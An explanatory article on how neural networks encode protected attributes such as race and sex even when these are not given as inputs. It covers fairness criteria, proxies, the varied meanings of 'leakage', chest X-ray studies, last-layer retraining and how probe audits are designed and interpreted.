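# How trained models encode demographic attributes, and what it takes to remove them

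## Protected attributes, representations and parameters

A protected attribute is a demographic property, such as sex, race or age, that is not supposed to affect a decision. Developers of models for lending, hiring or medical diagnosis commonly leave it out of the data the model receives, but the model often encodes information about it anyway. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained neural networks on Twitter posts for tasks unrelated to demographics, such as guessing whether a post mentioned another user. They could then use the networks' internal activity to predict the writers' race, gender and age better than chance.

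That result leaves open whether the information affects the networks' predictions, whether a few weights or thousands are responsible for it, and whether an outsider could extract it. Researchers have often discussed these questions under one name, so it helps to start by describing the parts of a model.

### From input to decision

Take a network that detects disease in chest X-rays. Its computation runs in one direction:

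**X** (input) → **Z** (representation) → **R** (score) → **Ŷ** (decision)

X is the scan. Most of the network's layers turn X into Z, a list of perhaps several hundred or a few thousand numbers that summarises the scan. Z is also called an "embedding", especially when someone stores or shares it. The final layer turns Z into R, a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns R into the decision Ŷ, such as flagging the patient if R is above 0.5.

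Two more quantities are not part of the chain. Y is the true label, here whether the patient has the disease. Training uses Y, but it isn't available for a new patient. A is the protected attribute, which no step of the computation takes as an input. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) uses this same set-up and writes it as two functions, Z = g(X) and R = h(Z). Notation varies across the field. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes E for the representation and Z for the attribute, so its formulas can be misread.

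Both g and h contain neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant) and applies a fixed non-linear function to the total. In a worked example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, three input values and three weights produce a raw value of −2.0. The neuron then applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and outputs about 0.12 to the next layer.

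The 0.12 is an activation, while the weights are parameters, which are set by training. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) summarises the usual procedure, in which an algorithm takes a small batch of labelled examples, computes a penalty for the wrong answers, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. It repeats this until the penalty stops falling. After that the weights stay fixed, and every patient's scan passes through the same ones, but each scan produces new activations. Z is a set of activations, so each patient has their own Z. The statement that a model "contains" information about sex could mean that Z differs between men and women, or that someone has found the weights that make it differ, and the evidence for these two claims is quite different.

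Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, call a model's final layer the prediction layer and the layers before it the backbone. The prediction layer multiplies each entry of Z by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose Z had only two entries, one that tracked fluid around the lungs and one that tracked the patient's sex. With weights of 3 and 0, the prediction layer would give the same score to a man and a woman with the same amount of fluid, even though anyone reading Z could tell them apart. Glocker and colleagues therefore insist that finding an attribute in the representation is not enough to show that the prediction layer uses it.

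In real models, single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes in a review of definitions of "feature". Many researchers therefore look for directions in Z, which are weighted combinations of many neurons, rather than for one neuron per concept.

### Two groups of patients

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients in group 0 and 1,000 in group 1. The disease affects 200 patients in group 0 (20%) and 500 in group 1 (50%). The model receives each patient's scan but not the group label.

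Prevalence gaps like this are common in medical data, though usually smaller. Glocker and colleagues report them for two large public collections of chest X-rays. In MIMIC-CXR, pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, appears in 27% of White patients' scans and 16% of Black patients' scans. In CheXpert, the figures are 41% and 33%. Parikh and colleagues deliberately created wider gaps, closer to the example's 30 percentage points, by discarding three quarters of the positive cases from whichever group had fewer of them. The resulting gaps were 27 points in Adult, a dataset of census records, and 35 points in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants.

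### Measuring ranking and fairness

The most common measure of how well a score separates two classes is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a graph, but the number has a simpler reading. Draw one positive case and one negative case at random. AUROC is the chance that the positive case has the higher score, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(s₊ > s₋) + ½ Pr(s₊ = s₋)

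Suppose two sick patients have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy patients have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one. The sick patient has the higher score in five of these pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

AUROC needs no threshold, and an uninformative score gets 0.5 however rare the positive class is. Accuracy can be high for an uninformative model when the positive class is rare. In group 0 of the hospital example, a model that called everyone healthy would be right 80% of the time, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because every pair would be a tie. AUROC can also measure how well a score tells the groups apart, with "belongs to group 1" as the positive class.

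AUROC on the disease task does not settle whether a model treats the groups fairly. Three criteria for that come up again and again.

**Demographic parity** holds when the model makes positive decisions at the same rate in every group: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). If the model flags 350 of the 1,000 patients in each group, it satisfies the criterion. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls this statistical parity and considers it inadequate on its own, because it constrains only how many people in each group get a positive decision. A hospital could pick its 350 patients carefully in one group and at random in the other and still comply. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats this objection and adds that the criterion rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the true outcome is correlated with the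 attribute.

Their alternative is **equalized odds**, which compares only people who have the same true label. The model must flag the same share of sick patients in each group (the true-positive rate) and wrongly flag the same share of healthy patients in each group (the false-positive rate). Suppose it flags 160 of the 200 sick patients in group 0 and 400 of the 500 in group 1, which is 80% in both groups. If it also flags 80 of the 800 healthy patients in group 0 and 50 of the 500 in group 1, which is 10% in both groups, equalized odds holds. A perfect predictor always satisfies it. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker version, equal opportunity, that requires only equal true-positive rates.

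**Calibration by group** is a condition on the score R rather than the decision. It holds when, within each group, the actual risk among people with a given score equals that score. If 100 patients in group 0 and 100 in group 1 all have a score of 0.3, then 30 patients in each group should turn out to have the disease. A doctor can therefore interpret a calibrated score of 0.3 without knowing the patient's group. But a score calibrated by group does not generally satisfy equalized odds.

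An auditor could check all three from a spreadsheet with columns for group, true label, score and decision. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint statistics of those columns, not on how the model produced its output. The auditor therefore can't learn what Z contains from these criteria, and would need more than an inspection of Z to judge whether the model's decisions are fair.

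### Why deleting the attribute does not remove it

Deleting the race or sex column from a dataset is not enough to keep a decision from depending on that attribute, because other features stand in for it. Dwork and colleagues, who call this approach "fairness through blindness", and Hardt and colleagues, who call it "fairness through unawareness", both reject it for this reason. Hardt and colleagues call the stand-ins "redundant encodings" and credit the point to 2008 work by Pedreshi and co-authors.

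Dwork and colleagues give the example of redlining, in which a lender refuses whole neighbourhoods because most of the residents are poor or people of colour. The lender doesn't need to look at an applicant's race, because the address is a proxy for it. They also argue that in a long record of online activity, group membership may be "embedded holographically in the history". Deleting the fields for sex and "interested in" from a Facebook profile would almost surely not hide that a man is gay. They cite an informal study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the stated preferences of his male friends.

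A feature that stands in for an attribute in this way is a proxy. Some proxies work alone, such as names on a résumé, an example mentioned in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025). Others work only in combination, as when a person's browsing history reveals their gender although no single page visit would. Combinations are harder to eliminate by deleting columns, because each column can look harmless by itself.

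Even a single proxy can be easy to miss. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), written by an employee of the lending company Upstart, imagines a yes/no feature that is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for some of its members. If there are 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and 20 members have a "yes", guessing membership from this feature is 51% accurate. That is barely better than chance, and a check based on overall correlation would probably not flag the feature. But it identifies those 20 people as members with certainty, and a flexible model could use it to treat them differently. Sharma therefore measures how much a feature reveals at its most revealing value or range of values, instead of on average.

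He also adjusts for group size. Suppose a lender flags a feature only when one of its values makes membership in the group at least 95% likely. If the group makes up half the population, that value must be at least 19 times as common inside the group as outside it. If the group makes up 3%, the value must be at least about 614 times as common. A fixed cut-off would therefore fail to flag some strong proxies for small minorities.

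Deleting every proxy is not an attractive answer either, since many carry information the model legitimately needs. In Sharma's example, the length of a borrower's credit history is evidence of both their reliability and their age.

Text and image data may have no column for a protected attribute that an engineer could delete. Elazar and Goldberg note that a person's writing can be predictive of their age, race and gender, so any system that takes in raw text risks picking these up. More surprisingly, in work that Glocker and colleagues discuss, Gichoya and co-authors showed that neural networks could recognise a patient's racial identity from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Expert radiologists apparently cannot do this, or at least are not trained to. The image features responsible were still unknown when Glocker and colleagues wrote, so an engineer could hardly crop them out.

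### What "leakage" has meant

Much of the literature describes all this as "leakage", and the word has had at least three meanings.

For Elazar and Goldberg, an attribute has leaked if a classifier trained on the representation Z can predict it better than chance. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, borrowed the term from them but applied it to the model's outputs. Their "model leakage" is how well a separate classifier can guess the gender of a person in a photograph from those outputs, and their "dataset leakage" is how well it can do so from the correct labels alone. In one of their datasets, pictures of plates contain more women than men, so the label "plate" is already some evidence that the person is a woman. Melis and colleagues used "leakage" to mean a breach of privacy. In their setting, several parties train a model together and exchange weight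 updates, and one of them uses the updates to infer facts about the others' training data, such as whether a certain person appears in their photographs.

Recent papers still mix these senses. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (Chhaglani, 2026), a study of five speakers, uses "leakage" both for a statistical association within audio embeddings and for an adversary's success at recovering a speaker's identity from them. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), on language models that summarise text, puts "sensitive-attribute leakage" and attribute inference under one heading and measures both with probes, small classifiers trained on frozen representations.

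The trouble with a single word is that evidence for one claim starts to pass for evidence of another. If the hospital's Z differs between men and women but never leaves the hospital's own computers, no outsider has learned anything from it. Separate terms avoid the confusion:

| Term | What it means | What it would look like in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Z predicts A better than chance on a given population | A classifier trained on Z can tell group 0 from group 1 |
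| Prediction dependence | The model's output is statistically associated with A | The model flags one group more often |
| Use | The output or its accuracy changes when someone alters or removes the encoded attribute | Erasing group information from Z changes patients' scores |
| Localisation | Someone identifies the weights, neurons or connections through which A affects the output | Changing a few specific weights removes the effect |
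| Disclosure | An outsider learns a person's attribute from embeddings, weights, weight updates or outputs | A partner clinic receives Z and works out a patient's group |

The definition of encoding includes the words "on a given population" because, as Parikh and colleagues stress, whether Z predicts A depends on the people in the evaluation data as well as on the model. A network with fixed weights can encode an attribute more strongly at one hospital than at another because their patients differ.

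## How a model comes to depend on an attribute it was never given

A network's representation can encode a protected attribute for three reasons. The inputs may contain the attribute in some form. The training labels may correlate with it, in which case a network that learns it makes fewer errors in training. Or the network may have had general-purpose pretraining, which tends to keep whatever distinguishes one input from another. All three often apply to the same model, but not all of them lead its predictions to depend on the attribute.

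### What the inputs contain

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks can recognise race from chest X-rays. On X-rays the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99, even at hospitals that had supplied no training data. It was 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

The first check was whether other facts about the patients could explain how the image model predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55. The disease labels reached at most 0.61, and so did breast density combined with age. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. Training the image model on a set with an equal distribution of diseases made a large difference, lowering its AUROC to 0.75. Disease may therefore explain more of the signal than the labels alone suggest, but balancing a dataset usually means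 discarding images, which can also lower performance.

They also tried to find where in the image the signal was, but couldn't. Performance on one ninth of an X-ray was usually almost as good as on the whole. At 160 × 160 pixels the AUROC was still above 0.95, and even at 4 × 4 it was better than chance. Clipping the brightest pixels, to remove information about bone density, barely affected performance. Performance also held up after a filter removed broad shapes and kept fine texture, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray.

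Later work suggests that Gichoya and colleagues went too far in concluding that proxies and imaging-related factors did not explain the result. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites one follow-up that identified race from a histogram of grey levels, with all structure discarded, and another that found that technical settings such as the view position made a major contribution. *RadDiff* (2026), which compared X-rays of White and Asian patients, attributes race prediction largely to non-biological confounders. In heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* traced most of the signal to places outside the heart, such as the fat under the skin and image artefacts. *Bias in vital signs?* reports that even vital signs alone can be used to tell Black from White patients, with an AUROC of 0.74.

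These results mostly show what information the inputs contain. A network that can learn to predict race when trained to do so may not learn it while training to detect disease. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that diagnostic models "appear to make use of this capability", but their experiments did not test that. Sutariya and Petersen came closer to testing it by training a network to detect disease, freezing it, and training a race classifier on its features. The classifier's AUROC was 0.64 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.62 on CheXpert. These figures are far below those above 0.9, though the comparison isn't direct because Sutariya and Petersen left out side-view X-rays and used four racial and ethnic groups.

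### When one weight carries the dependence

A diagnostic network has a reason to pick up group membership if the disease is more common in one group. In the hospital example it affects 20% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. Suppose for the moment that the model does receive A as an input, and that the scan's features X are independent of A given Y. In other words, sick patients' scans look the same in both groups, and so do healthy patients' scans. Bayes' rule then gives the best possible log-odds of disease:

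log [Pr(Y=1 | X, A) / Pr(Y=0 | X, A)] = log [Pr(X | Y=1) / Pr(X | Y=0)] + log [Pr(Y=1 | A) / Pr(Y=0 | A)]

The first term on the right depends only on the scan; call it f(X). The other depends only on the group. It is the logit of the group's prevalence, where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). For group 0 that is logit(0.2), about −1.39, and for group 1 it is logit(0.5), which is 0. With A coded as 0 or 1, the formula becomes:

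log-odds = f(X) − 1.39 + 1.39 × A

The model needs only one parameter that involves A, a weight of 1.39 that multiplies the odds of disease by four for members of group 1.

Suppose the scan can show only one finding, which appears in 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. Seeing it multiplies the odds of disease by 0.8/0.1, or 8. In group 0, the odds rise from 0.25 to 2, a risk of 67%. In group 1, they rise from 1 to 8, a risk of 89%.

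| Group | Finding | Patients | Actually sick | Score with the weight at 1.39 | Score with the weight at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | present | 240 | 160 | 67% | 67% |
| 0 | absent | 760 | 40 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | present | 450 | 400 | 89% | 67% |
| 1 | absent | 550 | 100 | 18% | 5% |

Setting the weight to zero gives patients with the same scan the same score, whatever their group. But the scores still correlate with A, because group 1 has more sick patients and therefore more findings. The average score is now 33% in group 1 and 20% in group 0, a gap of 13 points, down from 30. A model that flags everyone with the finding flags 45% of group 1 and 24% of group 0, so it violates demographic parity. It satisfies equalized odds, since it flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy in both groups. But the scores are no longer calibrated for group 1, where patients with the finding score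 67% although 89% of them are ill.

The independence assumption often fails. If healthy hearts were larger on average in one group, a large heart on a scan would mean different things in the two groups. The best predictor would then have to treat heart size differently for each group, rather than just add a constant to the score.

If the dependence is a constant added to every log-odds in a group, it should raise the group's false-positive rate at a shared threshold but leave its AUROC unchanged, because the ranking within the group stays the same. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 117 chest X-ray models. On MIMIC-CXR, no model had a significant race difference in AUROC, but 107 had one in the false-positive rate. The groups with the highest and lowest rates typically differed by 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding.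 A constant should also raise the true-positive rate, but no race difference in that rate was significant, possibly because there were too few positive cases to detect one. The healthy patients' scans may also have differed between groups for medical reasons.

### When the model has only proxies

A real chest X-ray model has no column for A, only proxies. Call them W, and suppose they bear on the disease only by way of the group and, among patients with the same true label, are unrelated to the scan's disease features. If q is the probability that a patient with these proxies belongs to group 1, the patient's prior risk is 0.2 + 0.3q, and the group weight gives way to an offset:

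offset = logit(0.2 + 0.3q) − logit(0.2)

The offset is 0 when the proxies rule out group 1, 0.77 when they are uninformative (q = 0.5), and 1.39 when they establish that the person is in group 1. So a model can gain from weak evidence about the group without confidently identifying anyone's group.

There may also be no single weight to delete. If a hundred activations contribute equally to an offset of 1.39, each adds 0.0139, and zeroing one weight removes 1% of the effect. Many of those activations will also carry information about the disease. The one-weight case is therefore a limiting case, and only experiments that mask weights in trained networks can show how close real models come to it.

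Proxies in an image do not necessarily make the recorded attribute redundant. *Algorithm-agnostic significance testing in supervised learning with multimodal data* reports statistical tests on MIMIC-CXR that gave strong evidence that race helps to predict pleural effusion even when the X-ray, age and sex are known.

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the task. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* gives the example of COVID-19 and pneumonia models that learned which hospital an X-ray came from. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that a network fits a shortcut before the relevant features if the shortcut is frequent in the data and gives a stronger signal. The paper's experiments on ordinary networks support this result.

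Whether the hospital's 1.39 is a shortcut depends on where the prevalence gap came from. If the groups really differ in this population, the offset makes the scores more accurate, and the objection to it is about fairness. If the gap is an accident of how someone assembled the dataset, or if the model moves to a hospital with different patients, the offset is wrong.

### Encoding without any reward for it

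If label correlations were the only cause of encoding, a model trained without them would not encode the attribute. Khara, Trivedi and colleagues (2024) in effect tested this in *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*. They trained three networks to grade breast density from mammograms: one on Black women only, one on White women only, and one on both. Distinguishing race could not help the single-race networks grade density during training, because race never varied in their data. It could help the mixed network, because 52% of White women's studies and 40% of Black women's fell into the two densest categories.

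The team then froze each network and trained a new final layer to predict race. The AUROC was 0.81 for the network trained on Black women, 0.83 for the one trained on White women and 0.79 for the mixed one, so training on both races had not strengthened the encoding. A network trained specifically to predict race reached 0.95.

One reason may be that using race would have improved the predictions only slightly. Under the assumptions of the derivation above, a gap between 40% and 52% justifies an offset of only about 0.49, and any offset matters little when the image almost determines the answer. Density grading was also about equally accurate for Black, White and Asian women. Khara and colleagues take these findings as reason to be confident that the density model does not use race. The equal accuracy is some support for that, but the equal encoding is weaker support, because encoding alone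 doesn't show whether the model uses race.

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, had already found something similar in photographs of faces. They used the term "overlearning" for cases where a model trained for a simple objective also learns to recognise sensitive attributes that are not part of it. They trained a network to classify gender, then trained a second classifier to predict race from the network's last-layer representation. The second classifier was right 62% of the time, against 42.5% for always guessing the most common race, even though gender and race were almost uncorrelated in the data. Its accuracy was still 61% to 62% when the gender network had been trained on faces of only one race.

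To find out why a network learns an attribute it was never given, Song and Shmatikov compared networks trained to predict gender with networks trained to predict the sensitive attribute. The lower layers of both learned very similar features early in training. The researchers conjecture that varied data lead a network to learn general features, which also suit other tasks. In line with this, a gender classifier trained on pictures of 500 people ended up further from its random starting point than one trained on the same number of pictures of 50 people.

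Their baseline, though, was guessing rather than a probe on an untrained network. Even random layers preserve much of the information in an image, so some of the 62% may not come from learning. Chest X-ray research offers a better comparison. Sutariya and Petersen note that disease-detection models encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, which suggests that training on X-rays added little to the encoding of race.

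Broader pretraining may preserve more demographic information. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined a foundation model, one pretrained on a large dataset (here, more than 800,000 chest X-rays) so that others can adapt it to many tasks. They tested whether men and women, or pairs of racial groups, were distributed differently along the three directions in which the model's features varied most. The differences were significant in ten of the 12 comparisons, against four of 12 for an ordinary disease-detection network. Both networks had started from natural images, but they differed in training data and method, so the gap can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

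*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared another such model, CheXzero, with radiologists. CheXzero had learned from chest X-rays and their radiology reports, without disease labels. The team trained a probe on its frozen features and tested it on 480 X-rays balanced by sex, age and race. Three radiologists with over ten years' experience judged the same images. The probe's AUROC was 0.92 for recognising women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than chance on race. But the probe had learned from labelled examples, while the radiologists had no practice at the task, so the comparison is weak evidence of what people could do with training.

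### Retraining only the last layer

A network may encode both an attribute and the features that matter for its task. Researchers who study shortcut learning call the task-relevant features "core" and the shortcuts "spurious". In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue that ordinary training usually produces good core features and that the problem is how the last layer weights them.

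Kirichenko and colleagues ran one of their tests on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with blond hair as the label. Blond men make up 1% of the images. The group sizes imply that about 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. By the earlier formula, this difference would justify an offset of roughly 2.6 for gender, nearly twice the hospital's. A network trained in the usual way was right on 95.3% of images overall but only 46.9% in the worst of the four groups formed by gender and hair colour. The researchers then discarded its last layer and trained a new one on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 88.3%, while overall accuracy fell to 91.3%. The derivation suggests that this works because gender does not predict hair colour in a balanced set, so the best offset is zero.

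Another experiment used pictures of land birds and waterbirds on land or water backgrounds. When the background had matched the bird in every training image, the network got just 38.4% of the worst group right, but it got 94% when the background was plain grey. It had learned to recognise the birds even though the backgrounds alone would have been enough to classify the training images. Its output was close to the sum of a background term and a bird term, much like the sum of a group term and a scan term in the hospital formula. In other data, however, where the shortcut was a simple handwritten digit that always matched the label and the core feature was a photograph of a car or truck, training a new last layer could not recover the core feature well.

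Some researchers had reported gains from last-layer retraining even on data as unbalanced as the original. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that retraining helped substantially only when the new data were better balanced across groups than the original training data. The derivation predicts this, because giving weight to the attribute still helps the last layer fit unbalanced data.

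Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, found that retraining the last layer only partly removes a network's dependence on a spurious feature. They used images that joined a core picture to a spurious one, swapped each half in turn, and measured how much the output changed. In a normally trained network, the core half accounted for 69.9% of the total effect. Retraining the last layer raised this to 81.6%, compared with 95.6% in a network trained without the shortcut. The remaining dependence came largely from an earlier step that averages each feature over the whole image. Averaging mixes core and spurious signals into the same number, so the last layer can't reweight them separately. When Chew and Wang replaced the plain average with a learned weighting of image locations, the core share rose to 95.2%.

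It is broadly true that networks learn many features anyway and that the last layer strongly influences which ones they use, but that layer can only reweight the numbers it receives. Chew and Wang's remedy also needs the two signals to be in at least partly different areas of the image. On digits whose colour was the shortcut, it did no better than ordinary last-layer retraining. Race in chest X-rays may be more like the coloured digits than the joined pictures, because almost any ninth of the image was enough to predict it.

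## What a probe can recover from a representation

Most of the evidence that networks encode sex, race or age comes from probes. A probe's score depends on who is in the test data, how flexible the probe is and what baseline it is compared with, so two audits of the same network can give different results.

### A probe audit step by step

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether its X-ray network encodes group membership. An auditor first freezes the network's weights and passes every scan through the network once to get the Zs. After that, the auditor needs only a table of Zs and group labels.

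The second step is to divide the table into training, validation and test parts, keeping all of a person's scans in the same part. Glocker and colleagues did this with CheXpert, which has about three scans per patient. *TEMPER* (2026) notes for face recognition that an attribute is a function of identity, so every picture of a person has the same label. If a patient has scans in both the training and test parts, a probe can predict the label from features that identify the patient, without having learned anything that applies to other patients.

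A probe's test score can be much too high when the same people appear in its training and test data. In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026), which predicted Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, splitting the data by recording instead of by person raised the AUROC by 0.11 to 0.20. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), the AUROC of a probe for whether a language model's answers were correct rose by about 0.17 when questions about the same person could appear in both sets. Neither study predicted a demographic attribute, but the same mechanism applies to probes that do. Testing on people seen in training can still provide evidence that someone could match an embedding to a person on a known list. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026), which studied recordings of brain activity, uses such tests for that purpose and accepts only tests on new people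 as evidence that attributes are recoverable.

Third, the auditor trains the probe. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, s = w·Z + b, and training sets w and b so that s is high for one group and low for the other. The auditor uses the validation part to choose settings such as the learning rate. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) used three probes in this way: a linear one, one that copied the labels of the most similar images, and a small neural network.

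The auditor then scores the probe once on the test patients and compares the result with a baseline. One baseline is guessing, and another useful one is the same kind of probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. When Glocker and colleagues tried this on CheXpert, the AUROC for telling Black patients from the rest was 0.67 with random weights and 0.78 with the disease-detection network. More than half of the improvement over guessing, which gives 0.5, was therefore available without training the network. A network trained only on everyday photographs also reached 0.78.

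A third baseline skips the network and predicts the attribute from simple features of the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls this score the floor. The ceiling is the best score anyone could get from the full input, and Garg reports how far the probe gets from one to the other:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg compared published probes that predict users' age, gender, education and socio-economic status from the activations of the chatbot Llama-2-Chat with a classifier that used only short fragments of the conversations' text. The probes' accuracy was 0.94 to 0.98 and the classifier's was 0.92 to 0.98, so the probes showed little beyond what was already in the text. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal the attributes, and Garg concludes that they can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its users.

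### Unequal groups and different populations

In CheXpert, 78% of scans are from White patients, 15% from Asian patients and 7% from Black patients. A probe that always predicts "White" is 78% accurate, and one that always predicts "not Black" is 93% accurate. Balanced accuracy, the average of each group's accuracy, is 33% for the first probe and 50% for the second, the same as random guessing. AUROC is 0.5 for both. The two measures can still differ when a probe ranks members of a small group fairly well but almost never scores them above the threshold. Its AUROC is then good, but its balanced accuracy is close to 50%.

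Neither measure corrects for correlation between the attribute and the task. Suppose the hospital's Z contained only a perfect diagnosis. Because 50% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 are sick, ranking sick patients above healthy ones would still tell the groups apart with an AUROC of 0.65. In a test set where the disease was equally common in both groups, the same Z would score 0.5.

The right test set depends on the question. The 0.65 reflects real encoding, since anyone with Z could guess a patient's group better than chance. The balanced set shows whether Z reveals anything about the group beyond what the diagnosis does. Elazar and Goldberg wanted to measure this kind of additional information in a network trained on tweets, where men had written 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones. They trained and tested the probe on balanced data, because otherwise it could have predicted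 gender from sentiment alone.

Even with the model and the group sizes fixed, a probe's score can depend heavily on how many sentences contain an explicit demographic marker, such as "he" or "she". Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, tested six language models on gender, race, religion and age. The AUROC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute when every sentence had a marker, and between 0.67 and 0.73 when only 30% did.

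Most of the drop comes from the 70% of sentences in each group that have no marker. In a random pair with one sentence from each group, the chance that neither has a marker is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, and the probe can then only guess. In the other 51% of pairs, at least one sentence has a marker, and a very good probe ranks the pair correctly. The best possible AUROC is therefore 0.51 + 0.49/2, or about 0.755. The real probes scored slightly lower because they had only 300 sentences. The definition of encoding refers to a given population because the achievable AUROC depends on how common the markers are.

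Hai and Li also show why a low score on a small test may mean little. With 50 test sentences from each group, the AUROC of a useless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.058. Cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves as the test set in turn, widens the spread, so Hai and Li multiply the standard deviation by 1.4 to be safe. On that basis, a score below about 0.63 would not be significant at the 5% level. An auditor who got 0.55 from such a test should report that the sample was too small to rule out that the model encodes the attribute.

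### How flexible the probe should be

A linear probe can miss information that a representation contains. Suppose Z has two entries, each equally often +1 or −1, and the entries match for everyone in group 1 and differ for everyone in group 0. No weighted sum of the two separates the groups, so every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. A small neural network could learn to compare the entries and classify everyone correctly. Real cases are less extreme, but *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a study of chest X-ray models, found that nonlinear probes recovered some demographic signal even after a procedure had removed the linear part.

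The argument for linear probes is that a more flexible probe may learn the task itself, rather than show that the representation encodes the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that labelled each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types.

Their answer was a **control task**. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of the 45 tags at random and gave it to every occurrence of that word. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so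 the hidden layer mainly improved memorisation. Cutting that layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need controls but objected to the control task. They argued that the best model for such a task is one that only memorises, and that the task does not resemble natural language. Low selectivity therefore shows only that a probe could have memorised.

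Control tasks need some adapting for a demographic audit. Instead of giving each word a random label, the obvious adaptation gives each patient one and uses it for all of their scans. But if the auditor has split the data by patient, no probe can do better than chance on this task, because the test patients' random labels can't be learned from the training patients. A score clearly above 0.5 would point to a faulty split.

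A more useful control tests whether a probe relies on something that many people share, such as the machine that scanned them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for probes on a language model's reasoning steps. Those probes might have merely detected how far along the reasoning a state was, so one control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. A hospital could shuffle group labels among patients scanned on the same machine. If a probe trained on the shuffled labels did as well as the original, the original was probably detecting which machine was used.

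### Measuring the effort as well as the result

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring how hard an attribute is to extract, as well as the probe's final accuracy. In their setup, Alice knows everyone's representation and label, Bob knows only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. With two groups and no model, each label takes one bit. If both have a probe that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is about 0.15 bits when p is 0.9 and 3.3 bits when p is 0.1.

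Bob does not have the probe at the start, though, and the cost of getting it to him has to count. In the **online code**, Alice sends the first block of labels at full price. Both then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients and two different networks:

| Patients | Labels already available for training | Bits per label, network 1 | Bits per label, network 2 |
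|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Total bits** | | **380** | **510** |

Both probes end up performing equally well, so a conventional audit would rate the networks the same. The code is shorter for network 1 because its probe needed fewer examples. Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, so a complicated probe adds more to the code's length than a simple one. The two codes gave similar results.

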